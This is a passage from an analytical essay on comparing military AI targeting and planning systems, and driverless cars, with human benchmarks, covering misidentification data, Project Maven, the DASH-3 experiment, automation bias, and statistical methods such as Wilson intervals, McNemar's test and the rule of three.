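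Lewis found that misidentification often began with self-defence. Troops inferred hostile intent from behaviour that seemed threatening, such as someone digging beside a road that military vehicles used. CNA (2018), the research organisation he worked for, attributes about half of all US-caused civilian casualties in Afghanistan to misidentification. In one case, soldiers in an area of daily attacks mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men. In another, a helicopter crew attacked a convoy carrying women and children because it believed it was preventing an ambush. Soldiers also misidentified each other, and friendly fire caused 17 percent of American casualties in the major combat operations in Iraq in 2003.

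None of these percentages is an error rate per decision. The 17 percent is a share of casualties, so it depends on how many people the enemy hit as well as on how often Americans shot at each other. Suppose an army has 100 casualties, 17 of them from friendly fire. If the enemy had hit ten times as many soldiers and the army had made the same mistakes, there would have been 847 casualties, and the friendly-fire share would have been 2 percent.

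The figure of one half for Afghanistan has a similar weakness. If better weapons reduce collateral damage, misidentification will account for a larger share of civilian casualties even if troops misidentify no more people than before. To find an error rate, evaluators would need to know how many people and vehicles the troops examined, including those they correctly left alone. Suppose 50 of 100 incidents of civilian harm involved misidentification. The error rate would be 5 percent if the troops had made 1,000 decisions, but 0.05 percent if they had made 100,000.

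CNA gives a share of casualties, while Lawfare quotes experts who studied more than 2,000 incidents and attributed half of the incidents in Afghanistan to misidentification. The shares of casualties and incidents happen to be close in this case, but they can differ because a single strike on a wedding party can kill dozens of people and a shooting at a checkpoint may kill one.

The people who do the counting can change the result even more. The journalist Azmat Khan sued the Pentagon to obtain its assessments of alleged civilian casualties from air strikes in Iraq and Syria between 2014 and 2018, and received more than 1,300. *“Mistakes” in War* (2024), a law article she co-wrote, analyses them. The military had judged just over 200 of the allegations credible, and according to its files, misidentification was involved in only 4 percent of those cases. At the sites the New York Times visited,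 where Khan could interview survivors and examine wreckage, misidentification was a major factor in 17 percent of incidents.

Neither percentage covers all strikes, because the files contain only strikes that somebody complained about or reported, and the visited sites were not a random sample. But the fourfold difference suggests that a baseline built from a military's own records could make its people look considerably better than they are. The records contain only one case in which American officials went to the site to collect evidence.

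Some of the files also show how a false identification can appear to be confirmed. A task force looking for an explosives factory north of Raqqa saw white bags in a walled compound and judged that they contained ammonium nitrate. It hit a truck leaving the compound and saw what looked like secondary explosions, which persuaded officers to approve strikes on three buildings. A later review found no ammonium nitrate and no secondary explosions, only the blast reflecting off a nearby building. The compound was more likely a cotton gin. A scorer who used the apparent explosions as the reference answer would have marked the identification correct.

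More of the harm at the visited sites came from failing to notice that civilians were there. This was a factor in 37 percent of the credible cases that the Times visited, and these cases accounted for nearly three-quarters of the deaths and injuries at the sites. The analysts may have identified the target correctly in such strikes, so a machine could beat them at classifying vehicles and buildings without preventing most of these deaths. To find out whether the machine would reduce civilian harm, evaluators have to score the search for bystanders as a separate task.

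Human error rates also change. According to Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis, commanders in Afghanistan began a serious effort to reduce civilian casualties in mid-2009, with new guidance, better training and an emphasis on waiting when it was safe. Civilian casualties caused by the international force fell over time, with no apparent loss of effectiveness or increase in the force's own casualties. Reliable figures became available only in 2009, the eighth year of the war. A baseline from 2008, if anyone had measured one, would have been out of date within a few years. A military comparing a machine with its analysts should also ask what it would achieve by spending the same money on training and better optics, which help troops tell a long-handled tool from a rifle.

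### A misidentification from the inside

Statistics do not show why a well-trained person makes such a mistake. In *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026), published by West Point's Modern War Institute on 2 October, Ray Ramos describes one from his time leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan. In August 2009 his platoon was 20 hours into a 27-hour firefight in the mountains of Khowst. It had climbed from 7,000 to 10,000 feet and already taken casualties. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was tracking the patrol and closing in. His snipers reported seeing enemy movement through their powerful scopes, and the machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire. They hit the wrong location and wounded two Rangers, one of whom nearly lost his sight.

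All the inputs agreed, but this was weak evidence because they were not independent. The snipers and the machine-gunners were looking at the same ridge, and if they knew about the intercepts, they were expecting to see an enemy there. A human error rate measured with rested people in a quiet room could be much too low, because those conditions are very different from the twentieth hour of a firefight.

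Ramos thinks that software that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, but he does not conclude that a machine should have made the decision. He thinks autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean. But he argues that AI "computes; it does not judge," and that soldiers in close ground combat have to infer intent from context.

His own case fits the first part of that view better than the second. A warning system might have helped him, but his judgement failed even with every advantage he could have asked for. One incident cannot show how often platoon leaders fail, or whether a machine would have failed less often. Nobody knows how many times in those 27 hours Ramos and his men correctly decided to hold fire.

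### Soldiers against Project Maven

At least one published report has compared how well American soldiers and a military system recognise a specific object. The system was software from Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that led to the Maven Smart System. The Kyiv Independent, citing Bloomberg, reported that soldiers could correctly identify a tank in various types of imagery 84 percent of the time, while Maven's software was right closer to 60 percent of the time, falling to 30 percent in snow.

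These figures come from an earlier stage of Maven and should not be used to judge the current system, but they do show that the soldiers were far from perfect. They failed on about one tank in six, so a machine that reached 98 percent on the same images would clearly beat them at that task.

It would be a limited victory, however. "Identify a tank 84 percent of the time" most likely means that soldiers recognised 84 of every 100 tanks they were shown. If so, the figure covers missed tanks (false negatives) and doesn't measure how often soldiers mistook a tractor for a tank. The published comparison also has no human figure for snow. Soldiers presumably do worse in snow too, so the gap there could be smaller or larger than 24 points.

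According to a Lawfare discussion of Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson's book on Maven, more than half of the software's early detections were wrong. This figure concerns positive predictive value, so it cannot be compared directly with the 60 percent. Special operators in Somalia at first found the software useless and disconnected it. Yet during one live raid, an algorithm detected a person hiding in the bushes whom all the human screeners had missed. A machine that is much worse than people overall may still be right about cases they get wrong, which gives a military a reason to use the two together.

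### The DASH-3 comparison

A more recent comparison seems to show machines performing far better than people. In September 2025 the US Air Force ran DASH-3, the third Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming experiment, in Las Vegas. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's official account, reports that six teams from industry and one from the Air Force unit that hosted the event worked with American, Canadian and British operators.

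Humans and software had to plan courses of action, sequences of steps that would carry out a commander's intent. One might list the routes a bomber could take to a target and the refuelling, surveillance and suppression of air defences each route would need. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the effort, said that the machines produced recommendations up to 90 percent faster than traditional methods and that 97 percent of the best tool's recommendations were viable and tactically valid. The humans typically took around 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their options met the same standard.

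These percentages are the share of plans that someone judged workable, which is different from accuracy in the vehicle test. No one carried out the plans, so there was no outcome to check them against. The results depend on who the judges were, what they required, and whether they knew which plans came from a machine. The public accounts omit these details, along with the number of plans. A valid plan can still be a poor choice, and a machine could score very well by producing many similar valid plans without giving the commander a better option.

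The human baseline was weak, largely by design. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*, Ohlund says the organisers deliberately took the operators outside their normal training. The operators had an hour to solve problems across several domains, such as air, sea and cyberspace, although most had experience only of Air Force operations in the air. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The operators also had to work with unclassified approximations of their usual networks and data, and the organisers deliberately put them under stress.

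Both sides received the same briefing documents, about 20 pages, but the company behind the best tool had first adapted them for its software by normalising the data, adjusting the spreadsheets and translating the narrative text. The humans had to absorb the originals, and they often forgot or misremembered parts of them. Nobody knows how they would have done with a cleaned-up version and a searchable database. The test also compared the best of several tools with a typical human result. Comparing the best tool with the best human team, or the average tool with the average team, would have been fairer.

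The best tool was still probably much faster, and its ability to retain every figure in the briefing is an advantage that would carry over to other planning tasks. But the experiment cannot support the claim that software plans twice as well as trained staff. Generating courses of action was one of 13 steps towards an executable plan in the Air Force's framework. The main simulation did not include weather, so the organisers added closures and delays by hand. Ohlund himself said that none of the tools was ready for operational use or could replace human planners on its own.

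The preceding experiment, DASH-2, had a different result. Air University reports that two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, about as accurately as humans. In one case, a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90 percent. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reported some hallucinations (plausible but false outputs) in the earlier testing, but Ohlund's team observed none in DASH-3. Such large changes in performance between two sprints, or after one repair, are a reason to score an unchanged version of the software for longer than a few days.

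### What a human can add to an accurate machine

First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, an operator in DASH-3, called some of the AI's plans "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. Most militaries say they want to use such software this way, with a person checking and improving its output. Evaluators therefore need results for humans using the machine, as well as for humans alone and the machine alone.

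A silent run cannot measure the error rates of analysts working with the machine, because they never see its output. One solution is to randomly assign analysts to judge stored cases that have good reference answers, with or without the machine's help. The stakes are artificial, but random assignment makes it possible to attribute a difference in errors to the machine.

A person and a machine together sometimes do better than either alone, and the vehicle test shows when. The machine and the analysts disagreed on 50 of the 1,000 vehicles, and the machine was right about 40 of those. Both were wrong about ten others, with five errors of each kind. The table shows the results under different rules if each side first judges without seeing the other's judgement.

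| Rule for the final decision | Civilian vehicles classed as military | Military vehicles classed as civilian | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts decide | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| Machine decides | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Military only if both agree | 5 | 30 | 35 |
| Military if either says so | 30 | 5 | 35 |
| A perfect judge settles each disagreement | 5 | 5 | 10 |

The machine is right in 80 percent of the disagreements, so a person who settles them has to be right in more than 80 percent to do better than the machine alone. This is hard, because at least one side has already got each of these vehicles wrong. A reviewer who looks at the same image for a few seconds will probably not manage it, but one who can request a second camera angle might.

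If the military treats a vehicle as a target only when the human and the machine both identify it as one, the combined accuracy falls to 96.5 percent, below the machine's 98, but half as many civilian vehicles are in danger. A commander who cares most about civilians could reasonably keep the human check despite the lower overall accuracy. This benefit depends on the human judging independently of the machine, and automation bias threatens that independence.

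### An experiment on automation bias

In their aircraft experiment, Kahn and colleagues measured how people respond to advice from an AI. They compared 236 West Point cadets, surveyed in May 2025, with 702 people from nine countries who had attended university and were 25 or younger. The second group came from a larger survey in 2022.

After five practice rounds, each participant classified ten aircraft, some partly hidden, under time limits of seven or ten seconds. After giving a first answer, the participant usually received a recommendation, which was right or wrong at random. The researchers attributed it to either an AI or a human analyst and described that adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing. The participant could then keep or change the first answer.

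The researchers based their main analysis on the easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer themselves by looking carefully. They counted a switch to a wrong AI recommendation as automation bias, which occurred in 3.9 percent of the cadets' trials and 9.0 percent of the public's. These percentages seem to include trials in which the AI was right and no such error was possible. In a statistical model limited to trials with wrong advice, the estimates were 8.3 percent for cadets (95 percent confidence interval, 4.4 to 12.1) and 18.2 percent for the public (15.0 to 21.3).

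So the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public. Kahn and colleagues think that military education and exposure to AI may explain the difference, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The difference may also reflect how the cadets were recruited, as volunteers from a course that offered a few bonus points, or the fact that they were much better at the task from the start. The model adjusts for practice scores, but perhaps not for everything that made the cadets more careful.

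The researchers also looked for algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when it is good. They classed 44.4 percent of the cadets' trials and 45.1 percent of the public's as rejections of correct advice, and concluded that aversion was much more common than automation bias in both groups.

That conclusion looks doubtful. The researchers say they analyzed only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but the number of trials suggests otherwise. They report 516, close to the total of about 524 expected for AI advice of any kind, given 236 cadets, five easy rounds each and AI advice in four of nine conditions. If the analysis included every trial with AI advice, a cadet who answered correctly, heard the AI agree and kept the answer would count as having rejected correct advice. The 44 percent would then mostly reflect people who were right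 from the beginning. The researchers acknowledge that their measure cannot fully separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

Kahn and colleagues cite a real case of people rejecting good advice from a machine. In 1988, the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. In their account, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on its own mistaken judgement instead.

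Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 percent of trials when the adviser was described as extensively tested, and in 4.6 percent when it was described as still being tested. The public hardly distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues regard the cadets' behaviour as good calibration, and in ordinary life it would be sensible to give more weight to a well-tested adviser. But the researchers had randomised the advice, so the adviser described as well tested was no more likely to be right. The label alone made cadets more willing to change their minds, and a long test record could have the same effect in conditions where the system no longer deserves that trust.

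The experiment probably understates automation bias in one respect, because every participant had to commit to an answer before seeing the advice, which encourages independent thought. An analyst who receives a list of machine-selected targets sees the machine's answer first. The design also could not detect errors of omission, in which people miss something because the machine did not warn them. The advice was wrong about half the time, so participants had more reason to stay alert than people supervising a machine that is wrong 2 percent of the time.

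### Are the most reliable systems the most dangerous?

*From Reliability to Fit* (Pfaff, 2026), published in a journal of the US Army War College, relays an argument by John Zerilli and colleagues that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable. People's attention declines when they only monitor a display, and they tend to trust a system that is usually right even if they know it sometimes fails. A system that fails more often keeps its supervisors attentive.

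The psychological part of the argument has some support. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with an aid whose accuracy stayed high than with one whose accuracy varied. But the more reliable aid does not necessarily lead to more harm, since it also gives people fewer wrong answers to accept.

Suppose one machine is right 90 percent of the time and its alert supervisors catch six of every ten errors, so four errors remain per 100 cases. A second machine is right 98 percent of the time, but its supervisors have stopped checking, so two errors remain. The second machine is safer even without supervision. The first would be safer only if its supervisors caught more than 80 percent of its errors, and they would have to catch even more to make up for the correct answers they would wrongly overturn. In stable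 conditions, then, a more reliable machine is usually not more dangerous, if "dangerous" means producing more errors.

It becomes more plausible when conditions change. Suppose that in bad weather both machines are wrong in 30 of 100 cases, and that neither group of supervisors changes its habits. The alert supervisors let 12 errors through, and the inattentive ones let through all 30. If more than a tenth of the cases occur in bad weather, the second machine causes more errors overall, despite its better record in good weather. Supervising a reliable machine is useful mainly during such periods, but the supervisors are least likely to be paying attention when one begins.

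The number of decisions may rise as well. GZERO Media (2026) reports, citing Manson, that Maven could process around 1,000 targets a day before the military added large language models, and 5,000 afterwards. With 1,000 cases a day, the first invented machine would leave 40 errors after checking, while the second would leave 100 with 5,000 cases. These error rates are not estimates for Maven, but they show how a lower rate can come with more mistakes. Manson also says the process has become so fast that the ability to verify or cross-check is eroding.

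Accounts differ on how much checking happens in practice. The reports about Lavender described checks of about 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that operators had only seconds to decide are probably wrong, and attribute the way Israel used the system to the confidence levels that its commanders accepted. If they are right, the problem was more a policy about how much error to tolerate than the inattention of individual officers, and better training of supervisors would not fix that policy.

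A military can only assume that human supervision makes the machine safer until it measures how many of the machine's errors the supervisors catch. It can measure this by inserting cases with answers known to be wrong into the supervisors' normal work, in a protected setting where no strike can follow. The planted errors should be about as rare as the machine's real ones, because people who expect an error every few minutes will look harder. Rare errors make the test slow, so evaluators may need months to measure the catch rate for a machine that errs on 2 percent of cases.

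### Skill loss and the baseline

The longer people rely on a machine, the less practice they get at doing the task themselves. Pfaff warns that this can erode skills, especially cognitive ones, until they are hard to regain when needed. Analysts who only review flagged vehicles may get worse at finding military vehicles on their own and at recognising the machine's mistakes, since both require much the same skill.

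Any skill that analysts lose by reviewing the machine's output should not affect the original silent run, in which they do all the work without help, but it would affect any comparison made after the handover. Suppose the analysts' accuracy falls from 95 to 90 percent over three years of reviewing the machine's output, while the machine stays at 98. The machine's lead has grown from three points to eight, although the machine has not improved. A commander might read the wider gap as a stronger case for automation, even though automation caused the analysts' decline.

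It also means that if the machine failed, the 90 percent analysts would take over and the military would make twice as many errors as it did before it bought the system. To prevent this, the military could rotate some analysts through unaided work and score them against the same reference answers as the machine. This would use some of the labour the machine was supposed to save, but the military would have an up-to-date human baseline and people who could still do the job.

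## How many test cases give how much confidence

The human baseline, even if fair and recent, and the machine's score both come from a limited number of cases. In the invented vehicle test, the machine got 980 of 1,000 vehicles right. On a different 1,000 vehicles from the same roads, it might have got 973 or 987 right. Statistical methods can show how much chance could have changed the score, but they cannot correct for wrong reference answers or a test run in the wrong conditions.

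### The interval around 98 percent

Statisticians usually express this uncertainty as a 95 percent confidence interval. A method that Edwin Wilson published in 1927 suits scores close to 100 percent. Suppose the machine's true accuracy is *π*. In a test of *n* independent cases, its score will then vary around *π* with a standard deviation of √(*π*(1 − *π*)/*n*). Wilson's interval contains every value of *π* for which the observed score lies within 1.96 standard deviations, a distance that chance exceeds only about 5 percent of the time. With *p* as the observed score and *z* = 1.96, the two end points are

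(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

If the machine gets 980 of 1,000 test cases right, the confidence interval for its accuracy runs from 96.9 to 98.7 percent. Its true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.3 to 3.1 percent.

The 95 percent means that if evaluators repeated the whole test many times with fresh vehicles from the same source, about 95 in every 100 of their intervals would contain the true accuracy. This particular interval does not necessarily have a 95 percent probability of containing it, because that probability also depends on what was known about the machine beforehand. Nor does the interval predict the machine's score on the next 1,000 vehicles. That score will also vary by chance, so it could fall outside the interval more often than the true accuracy does.

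Larger tests narrow the interval, but slowly. Halving its width takes about four times as many cases.

| Cases | Judged correctly | 95 percent interval for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 98 | 93.0 to 99.4% |
| 1,000 | 980 | 96.9 to 98.7% |
| 10,000 | 9,800 | 97.7 to 98.3% |

The machine made 10 false positives in 500 cases, or 2 percent, and the interval for that rate is 1.1 to 3.6 percent. This is wider than the interval for all errors because it is based on only half the test cases. The evidence about a small group, such as buses, would be even weaker.

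### Comparing the machine with the analysts

The analysts got 950 of the same 1,000 vehicles right, which gives an interval of 93.5 to 96.2 percent. This doesn't overlap with the machine's interval, so the machine is probably better. But this comparison treats the scores as if they came from separate tests, when both sides judged the same vehicles.

A test that the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947 compares two sides using only the cases where they disagree. Both sides gave the same answer on 950 vehicles, so those results don't help show which is better. They disagreed on the other 50, and the machine was right on 40 of those.

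If the two were equally accurate, each disagreement would be equally likely to favour either side. McNemar's statistic measures how far the actual split is from even. It is the squared difference between the two counts divided by their sum, which here is (40 − 10)² / (40 + 10) = 18.0. By convention, a value above 3.84 is statistically significant, because chance alone would produce one only about 5 percent of the time. Chance would produce a split at least as lopsided as 40 to 10 in about one test in 40,000.

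Suppose the evaluators added 10,000 easy vehicles, such as tanks on a parade ground, and the machine and the analysts got all of them right. The machine's accuracy would rise to 99.8 percent and the analysts' to 99.5 percent, but McNemar's statistic would still be 18.0, so the extra vehicles would add no evidence that the machine is more accurate than the analysts.

The evidence is weaker for civilian vehicles alone. The analysts made 25 false positives and the machine 10, with five in common. That leaves a split of 20 to 5 and a statistic of 9.0, still well above 3.84. In a test a tenth of the size, the same overall proportions would give four disagreements in the machine's favour and one in the analysts'. A fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven 37.5 percent of the time, so a 100-case test would provide very little evidence either way.

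Evaluators can use the same reasoning to decide how large a test to run. If the two sides disagree on 5 percent of vehicles and the machine is right in 80 percent of the disagreements, about 500 cases give a 90 percent chance of a significant result. If the machine is right in only 60 percent of them, the same chance requires about 5,200 cases. If evaluators don't set the number of cases in advance, but check the statistic every week and stop as soon as it passes 3.84, they will find a significant difference between two equally accurate sides much more than 5 percent of the time.

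A statistically significant lead can still be small or unimportant. The machine's lead here is three percentage points, with an interval of about 1.6 to 4.4 points.

### Records without errors

A machine may also finish a test with no errors of a certain kind. Its true error rate is unlikely to be zero, but the test does limit how high it could be. If the machine errs with probability *p* on each case, the chance of *n* correct answers in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest error rate that remains plausible, evaluators set this chance to 5 percent and solve for *p*. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*, so *np* ≈ 3 and

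*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a system makes no errors in n test cases, evaluators can say with 95 percent confidence that its error rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 cases without an error, the upper limit is about 1 percent.

Showing that an error rate is below 2 percent takes about 149 error-free cases, and showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000. If one error occurs, the 30,000 rises to about 47,400, because the evaluators then have to rule out having seen only one error by luck.

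These are the minimum numbers, and a machine that only just meets the standard will usually fail the test. Even a machine with a true error rate of 1 percent, half the 2 percent limit, would get through 149 cases without an error only 22 percent of the time. A military that wants to demonstrate a low error rate therefore needs either a machine far better than the limit or a test much larger than the minimum.

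### Cases that fail together

All these calculations assume that the cases are independent, and cases from a drone mission rarely are. Vehicles filmed on the same afternoon often share haze, camera angle and road. If the haze makes the machine mistake one farm truck for a rocket launcher, it may well misidentify the next truck too.

Suppose the 1,000 vehicles came from 20 missions with 50 vehicles each, and the correlation between errors within a mission is 0.1. If the machine gets one vehicle wrong, its chance of getting any other vehicle from that mission wrong rises from its average of 2 percent to 11.8 percent.

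The standard correction is to divide the number of cases by the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of cases per mission and *ρ* is the correlation. Here the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9, so the 1,000 vehicles provide as much information as about 169 independent ones. The interval for the machine's accuracy widens from 96.9–98.7 percent to about 94.6–99.3 percent, which includes the analysts' 95 percent.

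Clustering also weakens the comparison with the analysts. If the disagreements cluster to the same degree, McNemar's statistic falls from 18.0 to about 3.1 and is no longer significant. They may cluster less, since haze that misleads the machine often misleads the analysts too, and the paired test ignores vehicles that both get wrong. Evaluators can check this by treating each mission as a single unit and measuring how much the machine's lead varies between missions, but with only 20 missions this estimate will be rough.

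More footage from the same missions adds little evidence. With a correlation of 0.1, 20 missions can never provide more evidence than 200 independent cases, however many vehicles each mission contains. If the military spread the original 1,000 vehicles over 200 missions, with five in each, they would equal about 714 independent cases. A three-year record along one road is therefore weaker evidence than its length suggests, and a shorter record from many different places could easily be better.

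### Combining the record with what was known before

Evaluators usually have some opinion of a machine before they test it. They may have seen an earlier version fail, or know that the machine's design resembles one that works well. Bayesian statistics combines this opinion, called a prior, with the test results to give a probability for each possible error rate.

A prior can be stated simply as a set of imaginary earlier cases. Suppose a sceptic expects 10 percent errors, about as firmly as if she had seen 10 errors in 100 cases. An optimist's prior is equivalent to having seen one error in 100. After the real test, with its 20 errors in 1,000, the sceptic has 30 errors in 1,100 and estimates an error rate of 2.7 percent. The optimist has 21 in 1,100 and estimates 1.9 percent. If the real test had covered only 100 vehicles, with two errors, their estimates would have been 6 percent and 1.5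 percent. A large enough test brings the estimates of people with different priors close together, at least for errors common enough to appear in it.

Someone who considered every error rate equally likely before the test would now put a 95 percent probability on a rate between about 1.3 and 3.1 percent. These limits are nearly the same as Wilson's, but unlike Wilson's they support a statement about probability, though only for someone who accepts that prior.

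An evaluator's prior matters much more when faults are rare. Suppose a machine either has a hidden fault that shows up in one case in 1,000 or is sound and fails in this way once in 100,000. It gets through 3,000 cases without failing. A sound machine would do so 97 percent of the time and a faulty one 5 percent of the time. An evaluator who initially gave the fault a 50 percent chance should now give it about 5 percent. One who started at 90 percent should still give it 32 percent. Both have reasoned correctly from the same record, and they would need more cases or an inspection of the software to agree.

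Evaluators can also use a prior to include records from older software. If the developers have made a modest change, evaluators might count the old version's 20 errors in 1,000 cases as four in 200 and then add the new version's results. How much to discount the old record is a judgement, which they should make when they set the pass mark.

### Why testing cannot prove very low failure rates

In a Bayesian calculation that treats every error rate as equally likely before testing, a system that handles 1,000 cases without error has only about an even chance of handling the next 1,000 without error. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini made this point about safety-critical software in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). Past success can support confidence in roughly as much future use as the test covered, but not in a hundred times as much. Littlewood's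 *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* describes the levels of reliability that anyone can scientifically claim as "relatively modest".

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test software to the standard for aircraft controls. That standard allows a probability of failure of at most one in a billion during a ten-hour flight. A system that just met it would run for an average of 10 billion hours between failures. Testers with one copy would wait an average of more than a million years to see one failure, and with 10,000 copies they would wait 114 years. Test budgets for such expensive systems rarely allow more than ten copies, and one failure would still give only a very rough estimate of the failure rate.

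Developers can also fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate from the improvement, but reaching a very low failure rate this way can still take impractically long. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from an experimental program whose failure rate fell from 98 percent of inputs to less than 0.1 percent as developers removed six bugs. If the trend continued, developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aircraft standard, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years.

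Butler and Finelli identified one exception. Testers can demonstrate very low failure rates in a practical time if a system receives inputs rarely and they can replay those inputs quickly. If a system handles one input a day and each input takes a tenth of a second to test, the testing would take a little over a year. Vehicle classification seems closer to this exception than flight control does, since a computer can sort stored images very quickly. But testers also have to establish whether each answer was right, as Butler and Finelli point out. In a war, that may take days of investigation for a single vehicle.

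A few thousand test cases can measure a 2 percent error rate well. The proposed limit on what testing can show applies to far rarer disasters, such as a fault that makes a weapon treat every vehicle in a refugee convoy as hostile. Ashmore (2014), of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, is more hopeful in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*. He argues that measuring software reliability is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not practical in every case. Where it is possible, he thinks developers who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

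The best-known calculation of this kind is for driverless cars. *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, starts from the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that their rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Showing that the cars were 20 percent safer than human drivers would take about 11 billion miles, or 500 years for the same fleet.

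### Waymo's record against human drivers

Ten years later, Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi business, has almost reached the smaller of those distances. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five American urban areas up to the end of June 2026. Its record provides the best-developed public comparison of an autonomous machine with a human benchmark. Waymo's cars were in control, unlike the machine in a silent run. They didn't face the same situations as the human drivers, so there are no matched cases for McNemar's test, and the comparison has to use crashes per mile.

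Waymo reports 82 percent fewer crashes that caused an injury than average human drivers would have over the same distance in the same areas, 95 percent fewer that caused a serious injury or death, and 93 percent fewer injury crashes with pedestrians. It still does not report fatal crashes separately, because it has not driven far enough to detect a statistically significant difference. Its figures imply about three crashes with a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 58. Because three is such a small number, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85 to 99 percent, which is a large improvement even at the lower end.

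The results for single cities need more care. Waymo had no such crashes in Los Angeles, Austin or Atlanta and lists a 100 percent reduction for each city, but the true rates may not be zero. The rule of three gives an upper limit for each.

| City | Driverless miles (millions) | Human benchmark, serious crashes per million miles | Upper limit for Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.15 | 0.04 |
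| Austin | 21.1 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.22 | 0.35 |

In Los Angeles, the record clearly favours Waymo. In Atlanta, human drivers would be expected to have about two serious crashes over the distance Waymo drove, but about 15 percent of the time they would have none by luck alone. Waymo's 100 percent reduction in Atlanta is therefore compatible with its cars being no safer than human drivers.

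Waymo has to report even light contact, while many drivers never tell the police about a crash. The company therefore raises its human benchmark for injury crashes to account for the estimated 32 percent that go unreported. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be roughly 74 percent instead of 82. Waymo also leaves out freeways and gives more weight to human crashes in the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It cannot adjust for the time of day, because the mileage data for human drivers are annual averages.

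The units have to match as well. A collision between two human drivers is one crash but two crashed vehicles. Nationally, there are 1.9 crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Comparing the number of Waymo cars in collisions with the number of human crashes would make Waymo look much worse than it is. A targeting test could go wrong in the same way if it counted the machine's errors per vehicle and the analysts' errors per strike.

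Outside researchers have checked an earlier part of the record. In *Rise of the machines*, a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the reports that companies file with the federal government on crashes of automated vehicles. They judged which of these crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police, instead of estimating how many human crashes went unreported. Of 736 crashes, 22 percent qualified, and 64 of these involved Waymo cars without a driver. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 1.28 such crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. The ratio is 0.32, with a 95 percent interval of 0.25 to 0.40, so Waymo's cars had 68 percent fewer such crashes per mile.

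The overall result is firm, but the figures for particular kinds of crash are uncertain. Waymo's rate of crashes with cyclists was 19 percent higher than the human rate, based on three crashes. The interval for the ratio runs from 0.38 to 3.69, so the cars could have been much safer or much more dangerous than human drivers around cyclists. On Waymo's much longer record, the rate of injury crashes with cyclists is 86 percent below the benchmark. The IIHS researchers also found that the crash rate in Austin was 3 percent higher than the human rate, but this was based on only two crashes.

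Teoh and colleagues acknowledge that deciding which crashes a person would have reported is subjective, and they relied on mileage that Waymo supplied. They also point out that 31 of the 64 cars were empty, which lowers the injury rate without making the driving better, because nobody was inside to be injured. Empty cars do not explain most of the difference from human drivers, because crashes without injuries were also much rarer.

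Other companies do not publish enough mileage for the same check. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a study of automated driving systems, compares the mix of crash types instead and covers every company that files reports. Its findings agree in direction with those of the crash-rate studies. But like the shares of casualties from Afghanistan, the mix of crashes cannot show how often anything went wrong. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), IIHS president David Harkey called the cars safer than human drivers "on a limited scale". He added that the present data system was not good enough for monitoring a large expansion.

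Some critics also argue that comparing Waymo with the average human-driven car, which may be old or have a distracted driver, mainly shows the value of automatic emergency braking, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo had 92 percent fewer injury claims than the overall driving population and 90 percent fewer than drivers of the newest cars. This partly answers the objection, since modern equipment seems to explain only a small part of the lead. However, Waymo took part in the study, and a comparison with sober, attentive drivers is still missing because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

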